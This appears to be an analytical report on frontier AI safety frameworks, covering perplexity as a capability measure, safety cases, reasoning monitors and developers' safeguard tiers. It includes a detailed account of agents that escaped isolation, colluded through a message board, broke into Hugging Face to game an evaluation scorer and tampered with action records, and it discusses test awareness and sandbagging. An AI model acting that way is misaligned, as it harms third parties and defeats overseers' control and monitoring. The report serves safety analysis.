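Small changes in prediction have come with large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began to solve important ones in quick succession. That resembles a breakpoint, but nobody had identified it in advance. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, went further, saying that not one person on Earth had predicted it.

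Breakpoints may exist, yet developers might find them only by building a model that has already passed them. This possibility is a problem for capability-tiered frameworks, and it is part of Pachocki's case for agreeing on common limits to development.

He also lists four problems with the measure:

- Developers use different training data and different test texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. His own figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase.
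- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows how low it can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller reductions should bring larger gains in ability.

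The last problem would make it hard to define tiers by perplexity. If each further reduction of 0.05 brings a bigger gain in ability, then each tier of equal width would span a larger increase in danger than the one before.

The third seems the most serious. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology during that plateau, so better text prediction wasn't what brought the company to that threshold. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score similarly. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, whereas GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack.

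Perplexity fits OpenAI's cyber ratings somewhat better. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, the generation that includes the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This is weak evidence at most, because it is a single coincidence.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the plateau in OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He also points out that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and a better model could get the same score as its predecessor.

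Other critics question what the score means. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), which appeared before Pachocki's post, shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, a model can have very low perplexity on a sequence it predicts incorrectly, and that ranking models by perplexity won't always pick the more accurate one. These problems matter less for OpenAI's figures if they all come from the same kind of model and text, but they would matter a lot for a limit shared across companies.

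### The biology threshold and a laboratory trial

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the biology safeguards that several companies added in 2025 as precautionary. It therefore remained unclear whether the models helped novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial much like the one Karnofsky had proposed. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus, using either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

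Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95 percent interval for the effect runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 times the internet group's success rate. A fivefold improvement therefore looks unlikely, but a doubling is quite possible. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

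Completing the core sequence is also an all-or-nothing score, and the results for the separate tasks differ slightly from it. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. A small benefit spread over many steps would produce roughly these results, but they are also compatible with no benefit.

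The laboratory trial is evidence against a sharp increase in danger from novices at the time of the precautionary decisions. If AI helps novices write much better plans, as it did in Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4, but doesn't make them more likely to finish the laboratory work, hands-on skill may be the main obstacle. The two trials used different tasks and participants, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

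The trial's null result doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to add safeguards. It came out about nine months after Anthropic's decision, and a company that had waited for it would have spent those months without the added safeguards, not knowing whether they were needed. The result suggests that the companies applied the threshold before any large rise in novices' success, which is when a precautionary threshold should apply.

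The trial can't show how close mid-2025 models were to causing a steep rise in novices' success. If the core sequence had three stages and novices had a 40 percent chance of passing each one, about 6 percent would finish. At 70 percent per stage, 34 percent would finish, and at 90 percent, 73 percent would. Later models could cause a steep rise just by making each stage somewhat easier. A null result for mid-2025 models is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026. It also has no bearing on the higher thresholds, which concern experts and new weapons.

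### Where a step is a good description

In cybersecurity, a step function describes the risk to a single target well. A network with fixed defences can go from safe to defeated within one generation of models, as Zero Energy did. A step is less accurate for the world as a whole, because networks differ in how many stages an attack takes and how closely people watch them. Each network becomes vulnerable at a different level of capability, so the overall risk across thousands of them rises more like a slope. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a point on that slope, at which "many" hardened systems have become vulnerable. That is a sensible place for a boundary, but systems that become vulnerable earlier need protection too.

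Harm from biological weapons could rise in a step as capability increases. A weapon either works or doesn't, and few groups try to make one, so there are fewer outcomes to average into a smooth curve. But nobody has measured where the step is, and the thresholds for novices are best understood as deliberately early estimates. The evidence would support a slightly higher or lower threshold just as well.

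The thresholds for AI research are mostly a matter of convenience. The Epoch index provides no evidence that a doubling in the speed of progress, which Anthropic uses, is a more natural boundary than a 1.8-fold or threefold increase. Pachocki, however, describes one way a real step could occur. He thinks AI could produce a burst of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and computing power however good the ideas are.

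## Where safety methods stop working and whether the tiers mark it

The safeguards that AI models need may change abruptly even if the danger from the models rises smoothly. A developer that relies on an isolated network to contain a model needs a new method as soon as the model can escape, even if only a small improvement made escape possible. This is the strongest argument for treating the required safeguards as a step function, and it depends as much on the limits of the safeguards as on the capabilities of the models.

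### Four arguments that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. "Unlikely" might mean a chance below 0.1 percent over the period of use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What would defeat it |
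| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nobody watching it | The system gains the ability |
| Control | The system might cause one if left alone, but the measures around it prevent this | The system or its users can get past the measures |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour in tests doesn't carry over to real use |
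| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe | The advisers are mistaken or dishonest |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as systems get more powerful. The inability argument has the clearest point at which it stops working. To make it, a developer must show that the system fails rule-out tests even after training on the tasks. If the system succeeds, the developer can no longer make this argument and needs monitors and barriers that were previously unnecessary.

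The later changes can be more gradual, because a developer can combine arguments. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something terrible and the control measures to fail. To keep the total chance at 0.1 percent, the developer has to show the following:

| Chance that the control measures fail if the model tries | Highest acceptable chance that it tries |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |
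| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

A developer whose control measures gradually weaken could compensate with gradually improving evidence that the model is trustworthy. The developer would suddenly need a new method only if that evidence weren't available, and at present it mostly isn't. Clymer and colleagues think fundamental research advances will probably be necessary to show that an advanced system isn't just behaving well while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave.

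They also rated sixteen specific arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they can provide, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. Arguments based on monitoring and on reasoning in readable text were among the highest-rated, and there is now evidence about how well both continue to work.

### Models that recognise tests

Arguments from inability and from trustworthiness both rely on tests, which are harder to interpret if the model recognises them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that signs of this awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one experimental run. The true figures could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without showing it.

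In his post on perplexity for OpenAI, Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of testing and training, and he expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to get worse.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 20.6 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 7.9 percent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90 percent, they will measure 1 percent, and at 99 percent, 0.1 percent. Behavioural tests can therefore remain useful for a while as awareness rises, then become badly misleading.

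Capability tests have some protection against this. Evaluators can train the model on worked examples of the task. If the model still fails, Clymer and colleagues consider that strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies the examples cover. Tests of trustworthiness have no equivalent, because evaluators want to know what the model would do without being trained or told to do it.

Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's agents knew they were doing an evaluation and wrote at length about how its scorer might work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many kept attacking the company days after they had found the correct answer, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version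 of the scorer made no such check, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI reports that this monitoring has become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki is looking for a replacement and wants the industry to agree to limit development until one exists.

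A decline in a monitor's reliability may have little effect at first, because a long attack gives the monitor many chances to notice something. If it catches each harmful step independently with probability r, it catches at least one of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Chance of catching each step | At least one of 10 steps | At least one of 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
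| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

For a 100-step attack, reducing the monitor's chance of catching each step from 50 to 10 percent hardly matters, while reducing it from 1 to 0.1 percent removes most of the protection. The formula is too optimistic, though, because if a model leaves its real plan out of its reasoning, the monitor may miss every step for the same reason. The monitor also has to notice the attack before the damage occurs.

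Written reasoning was still very informative in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion describes the agents' reasoning as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found many agents interested in tampering with the record of their actions, but not the record of their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning.

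So monitoring probably would have worked on the models involved in the intrusion, and it became less reliable with Astra, which OpenAI placed in its next tier. A threshold around that point would suit monitoring. But the definition of Critical doesn't mention monitoring, so any match between the tier and the point where monitoring weakens is a coincidence.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest recent failure of isolation. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit software flaws. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, took part in the attack. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and stop them from contacting one another. They got around both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems without any instruction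 from OpenAI to do so.

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran the research model, and the rest ran Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer.

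The arguments that Clymer and colleagues call inability, control and trustworthiness all failed in the same week. The agents were able to break into a real company, and the isolation didn't hold. They also weren't trustworthy. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for some time before the attack, and more than 90 percent of them joined in, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused, and some tried to stop others.

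OpenAI may be right to blame a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but Clymer and colleagues had already identified rare inputs and unfamiliar settings as the main difficulties for a trustworthiness argument. A model's behavior in ordinary use is weak evidence of what it will do when a thousand copies of it are working together and asking for help.

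### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, and the monitors that read the models' reasoning didn't cover these evaluations.

OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on what the monitors covered. According to the technical report, they focused on internal coding rather than research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says they also covered the largest training runs, which the company had considered among its riskiest work. In both accounts, OpenAI had treated capability tests as a lower priority.

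OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board, and decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

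In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, its production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. But METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an escape that others then joined, the expected number of starts would be 20. Reducing that by a factor of 100 gives 0.2, which still leaves about an 18 percent chance of at least one.

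### Whether the breakpoint lay below Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Models that reached High in cybersecurity also needed safeguards against misalignment, but only for deployment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down work on Astra until the right safeguards were ready.

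Neither model in the Hugging Face intrusion had a Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, the day after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI rated Sol as High, explaining that in its tests the model couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI repeated the High rating in August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and added that Astra hadn't taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

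OpenAI's reports don't give the research model a tier. It can't have been rated Critical, because OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated at that level. The technical report describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol and trained to be more persistent and better at working with other agents.

The research model may have reached Critical without OpenAI noticing. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments." If Hugging Face counts as a hardened target, there is a good case that the research model met the threshold's second condition, which concerns new kinds of attack, at least when many copies worked together. In that case, the threshold may have been set at a reasonable level, and OpenAI's mistake was to classify the model too late.

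But it would have been difficult to classify the model earlier. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure how good a model is at hacking, so the intrusion happened during the kind of test that would have informed the model's rating. If safeguards during development begin only once a model is rated Critical, the developer has to run its most dangerous tests before those safeguards apply.

There is also reason to expect isolation to fail below Critical, because escaping one environment by one route is much easier than developing exploits for many hardened critical systems, which the threshold's first condition requires. A steadily improving model will usually be able to escape a particular research environment before it meets that condition.

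Greater hacking skill may not have been the main change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the older GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious flaws that Sol found. OpenAI did see that GPT-5.6 was more likely to go beyond what users intended, though it rarely did so. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. A cybersecurity threshold doesn't measure persistence or willingness to cooperate with other agents.

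The number of agents mattered too. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A tier that is right for one copy of a model could therefore be wrong for a thousand copies.

OpenAI's isolation, as it was in July, probably stopped working at a capability level below Critical. OpenAI seems to have accepted something similar, since it now requires monitoring for all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, which is in the High tier. The evidence is weaker for Sol than for the research model, because Sol agents were a small minority and partly relied on what the others had found. A better-built environment might also have contained both models, so the incident doesn't establish a general capability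 level at which isolation stops working.

The problem affects more than one model and more than one company. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Nineteen days later, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

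### Investigating AI with AI

METR's investigation also gives an early example of what deference could look like. The investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. The agents produced well over a thousand pages.

METR checked samples by hand but found this difficult. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which made some deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

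Clymer and colleagues would allow deference to AI advisers only after a developer had shown them to be trustworthy. METR couldn't show that, but the investigation would have been infeasible in the available time without AI. People may have to rely on AI systems' judgement well before they have good grounds to, because the systems produce more material than anyone can read.

### Thresholds that refer to a method's failure

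Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had two thresholds that came close to marking where a safety method stops working. It called them instrumental reasoning levels:

- Level 1 closely resembled Google's current threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reached it when, without further safeguards, Google couldn't rule out a significant loss of human control.
- A model reached level 2 when Google couldn't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

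Google's current framework has no separate threshold like level 2.

Most other thresholds refer to harm in the outside world or to work a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings doesn't specify whether monitors would catch the sabotage it describes. OpenAI's research categories, which include sandbagging, have no thresholds.

The models in the July incident would plausibly have reached level 1, since they evaded OpenAI's isolation and operated for days before anyone understood what was happening. They probably wouldn't have reached level 2, because their reasoning revealed what they were doing. Google's levels would thus have pointed to the missing safeguard, a monitor reading the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI's cyber tiers didn't require for these tests. This comparison benefits from hindsight, and OpenAI would still have needed to test the research model for stealth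 before running ExploitGym.

If a threshold is set at the point where a safety method fails, the developer knows which safeguard to replace when a model reaches it. Developers can test for this quite directly by having a model try to get past the safeguard and counting how often it succeeds. For control arguments, Clymer and colleagues recommend assuming that some models and users will pursue the best strategy available to them, so the developer only needs to know whether a model could escape, not whether it wants to.

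But a threshold of this kind moves whenever the safeguard changes. A developer with a better monitor could place a model below level 2 while another placed the same model above it. Both placements would be correct, since the developers face different risks, but this makes companies difficult to compare. The test may also fail for the same reason as the safeguard, because a model that can deceive its monitors might be able to underperform on the test deliberately.

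Thresholds based on outside harm avoid some of these problems. They stay fixed as safeguards improve, and they cover misuse and theft, where it may not matter whether the model can evade its developer. They also don't require expensive safeguards for a weak model just because its reasoning is hard to read.

The two designs work better together because a harm threshold identifies which models need reliable safeguards, and a test of the method shows whether the current safeguards are still reliable. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to test its isolation against any model rated High in cybersecurity before using that isolation for ExploitGym. An unrated research model of similar scale would need the same test until OpenAI could show that the model was less capable.

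## Which safeguards are specified for each tier and which are left open

In the step-function model, each tier needs a value for sₖ, the strength of its safeguards, so that a developer knows what to do when a model reaches the tier's capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google specify safeguards in some detail for their lower tiers and in much less detail for the higher ones.

A developer can specify a tier's safeguards to four different degrees:

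- Named controls are particular measures, such as multi-factor authentication for everyone who can reach a model's weights. An auditor can check them easily, but a thief may still get past all of them.
- A stated result is something the safeguards must achieve, such as withstanding theft by organised criminals. The developer chooses the methods, and testers can try to show that they fail.
- A procedure is a series of steps, such as writing a safety case and having senior staff approve it. Outsiders can check that the developer followed the steps, but they can't tell beforehand how strong the safeguards will be.
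- An open tier has no safeguards on paper. The developer may promise to write them later, or to halt until it has.

A phrase counts as a result here only if the safeguards could clearly fail to achieve it. Reducing risk to "an acceptable level" doesn't count, because the developer decides what is acceptable.

### The tiers graded

The table covers Anthropic's 2025 policy, its 2026 policy (version 3.0, as described by GovAI), Google's current framework, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Quotations for Anthropic's 2026 tiers are GovAI's words, and all others are the developers' own.

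| Framework | Tier and kind of safeguard | Degree | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | ASL-2, deployment | Named controls | "bug bounty for universal jailbreaks" |
| | ASL-2, security | Named controls and a result | "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers" |
| | ASL-3, deployment | Result | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" |
| | ASL-3, security | Result | "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" |
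| | AI R&D-4, misalignment | Procedure | "we will develop an affirmative case" |
| | ASL-4, deployment | Open | "We plan to add more information" |
| | ASL-4, security | Result | "protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries" |
| | AI R&D-5, misalignment | Procedure (provisional) | "we also expect an affirmative case will be required" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Named controls, in outline | "classifier guards, access controls, and security controls" |
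| | High-stakes sabotage | Procedure | "detail its models' capabilities and monitoring practices" |
| | Automated R&D | Open, apart from non-binding goals | "pursue the relevant goals" |
| OpenAI | Below High | Nothing required | "recommend no further action" |
| | High, security | Named controls | "strong multi-factor authentication" |
| | High, misuse | Procedure | "should not be construed as a definitive checklist" |
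| | High, misalignment | Procedure | "many of the techniques require further research" |
| | Critical | Open, with a halt | "halt further development" |
| Google | Below every threshold | Nothing required | "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" |
| | TCLs, deployment | Procedure | "subject to residual risk assessments" |
| | TCLs, security | Procedure | "assess that the level of security applied is adequate" |
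| | CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, security | Result | "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors" |
| | AI research acceleration CCL, security | Result | "prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure, and prevent data exfiltration" |
| | AI research automation CCL, security | Result | "exceptional security", at RAND's level 4 |
| | All CCLs, deployment | Procedure | "supplemented with a safety case" |

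Anthropic's 2025 policy was less specific at higher tiers. For ASL-2, it included details such as visitor logs at the offices and security keys for sensitive work. For ASL-3, it mostly stated the results that safeguards should achieve, and for ASL-4 it had one phrase about security and nothing about deployment. OpenAI's framework lists controls for High and calls for a halt at Critical. This is probably because developers can describe measures they already use, or are about to use, much more easily than measures for models they haven't built.

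Security is also specified in more detail than any other area. Misalignment is specified in the least detail, since no tier in the table has named controls or a stated result for it.

Specifying that a tier needs no extra safeguards is different from leaving its safeguards open. Google requires nothing extra of a model below every threshold because it considers such a model safe enough. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards as part of ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL).

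### Anthropic's ASL-3 standards

Anthropic set seven criteria for ASL-3 deployment. It had to map out how attackers could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and have red teams attack them. It had to quickly find and fix new jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk. The last two criteria covered trusted users who get a version with fewer safeguards, and partner companies that run the model on their own platforms.

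The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a pass mark. It required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that would make them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other tools would. Anthropic didn't set how many hours of testing were needed, how much access testers should have or what score would count as a pass. It argued that a sensible pass mark depends on other safeguards, such as how quickly staff can respond to a jailbreak. That is reasonable, but it means two teams could apply the same standard and reach different conclusions.

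For ASL-3, Anthropic listed the attackers its security had to withstand and the broad kinds of controls it would need, including encryption, tight limits on access, traps for intruders and tests by outside experts. It expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or closely related work. The three frameworks give numbers for few other safeguards.

Anthropic published the details in October 2024 in a separate plan that it described as non-binding. For security, staff would need another person's approval for temporary access to model weights, computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Specialists would also search the offices for hidden surveillance devices.

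The plan for deployment had four layers:

1. Access controls would match the safeguards to the user, with a vetting process for partners who needed looser ones.
2. Classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time.
3. Slower monitors would look again afterwards. A cheap model could scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one.
4. Staff would look for jailbreaks that had worked, then retrain the classifiers to catch them.

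If each of the last three layers missed one dangerous exchange in five, and the misses were independent, 0.8 percent would get past all three (0.2³). The real figure would probably be higher, because an input that gets past one classifier may get past a similar one. The third and fourth layers act after the user has received an answer, so they limit repeated misuse more than they prevent a first success.

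The first version of the policy prescribed more specific safeguards for ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with required outcomes so that it could change its methods as it learned more. Readers of the policy alone could therefore learn which attackers the model weights had to be protected from, but not how Anthropic would protect them.

### OpenAI's safeguards for High

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for security, listing controls for High without specifying which attackers they should stop, beyond "external and internal adversaries". The controls include multi-factor authentication on company-managed devices, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock staff to respond to alerts, and regular outside audits. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had every control on the list and still not know whether a criminal gang could steal the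 weights. Much of the list would suit any large software company, and OpenAI refers to general standards such as ISO 27001.

The security controls apply to a model that reaches High in any category. If it reaches High in biology, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the same misuse safeguards before release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. A model that reaches High only in AI self-improvement needs just the security controls.

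To choose misuse safeguards, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm. For each, it argues that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It picks safeguards to support the argument, a way to measure them, and an "efficacy threshold" they must meet. Possible measurements include how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak and how many accounts a red team can create without detection.

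OpenAI specifies in advance what it will measure, but not what results would be good enough. For example, it wants monitors to have high recall, which is the share of dangerous cases they catch. Recall of 90 percent and 99 percent could both count as high, but if users made 10,000 dangerous requests, the first monitor would miss 1,000 of them and the second would miss 100. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

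For misalignment safeguards, OpenAI can argue that a model lacks the ability to act alone, has good values, follows instructions, can't escape oversight, or has no access to anything it could use to cause harm. One suggested test is a "canary evaluation", in which a model tries to get past weaker copies of OpenAI's security controls. If the model can't get past them, the real controls will probably stop it too.

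OpenAI published that idea fifteen months before its agents broke out of their isolation and into Hugging Face. But it appears only in a list of examples, and the misalignment safeguards for the High tier applied to deployment, so the framework didn't require OpenAI to run the test before using ExploitGym. The same list includes sandboxing and limits on internet access, the kinds of safeguard that failed.

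OpenAI's leaders can accept any remaining risk and act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. For a High model, the firm commitments are therefore the security controls, a report on the other safeguards where the category requires them, and a decision by OpenAI's leaders.

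### Google's security levels

Google borrows RAND's security levels and adds one of its own, called 2+, for models that reach a misuse CCL:

| CCL | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | 2+ | The attackers whom the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences may make higher security not worth its cost |
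| Manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops slowly, and society can defend itself |
| AI research acceleration | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more dangerous ones, though the weights are only part of the system |
| AI research automation | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models |

Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. Google suggests adding an insider-threat team, background checks, searches of the training data for signs of tampering, isolated environments for untrusted inputs, and red teams that imitate well-resourced attackers. Google says these measures "may" be included, so none is required.

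Google's level 2+ is hard to place on RAND's scale. Google designed it to defend against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which are largely the attackers that RAND's SL3 should withstand. But Google reserves level 3 for a different threshold. RAND associates SL3 with two independent layers of security, and Google doesn't specify how many 2+ has. Google also adopts RAND's goals but not the concrete measures in RAND's report. Outsiders can therefore tell which attackers 2+ is meant to stop, but not how reliably Google expects to stop them.

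For cyberattack capabilities, Google expects that states might try to steal the model but recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop them. It weighs the cost of stronger security against the benefit and accepts some risk. In the step-function model, the sₖ it chooses may therefore be lower than the protection needed to stop every likely thief.

The levels are also recommendations. Google can accept a lower level if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer relied on the first exception, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others.

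For deployment, Google specifies a procedure in which staff develop safeguards, test them, estimate the remaining risk and submit the result to an internal governance body before release. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case, while one at a TCL needs only the risk assessment. Misuse safeguards apply to external releases. For AI research and misalignment, the procedure also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as building its security systems.

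### The tiers without safeguards

Anthropic's ASL-4 has the longest history of the open tiers. In 2023, Anthropic promised to specify ASL-4's abilities and warning signs before training an ASL-3 model. This promise was mainly about how to recognise an ASL-4 model. Anthropic dropped it on 31 March 2025, less than two months before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so writing a whole level at once would add needless complexity.

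The same update partly fulfilled Anthropic's promise by adding CBRN-4 and splitting the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It specified roughly which abilities would require ASL-4, but not the tests or the full safeguards. Anthropic could keep its promise to describe the safeguards in time without writing anything, as long as no model reached a threshold that required them. GovAI concludes that the ASL-4 standards "were never clearly defined", and Anthropic removed the name in 2026.

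OpenAI also left the safeguards for its Critical tier open, but with a stricter rule that it was supposed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No existing safeguards would be enough, which makes the tier look like the most demanding in the three frameworks, but OpenAI decides what the standard is. It can therefore end the halt by writing a standard it can meet, as long as the safeguards also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, which the framework requires separately.

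OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was still under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and announced stronger safeguards for it.

Google's gap is harder to see because Google has removed the tier, the second of its 2025 instrumental reasoning levels. For the remaining stealth and situational awareness threshold, Google lists possible safeguards such as limits on what a model can do, auditing, alignment training, and monitoring that includes the model's written reasoning. It doesn't specify which of these it would rely on if monitoring the reasoning stopped working.

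RAND has described what its SL5 security standard requires, but in 2024 it didn't think any company could achieve it yet. Karnofsky doesn't think any company can achieve it now either. According to GovAI, he led the development of Anthropic's 2026 policy and made this point when explaining why Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments.

None of the three developers requires SL5 at any tier. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry. Google recommends SL4 for fully automated AI research, but only if other developers adopt it too. Anthropic set itself the goal of starting ambitious research projects on security, and by April 2026 it had launched them and written more detailed goals for each.

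### How outside reviewers score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages, and suggestions for improvement.

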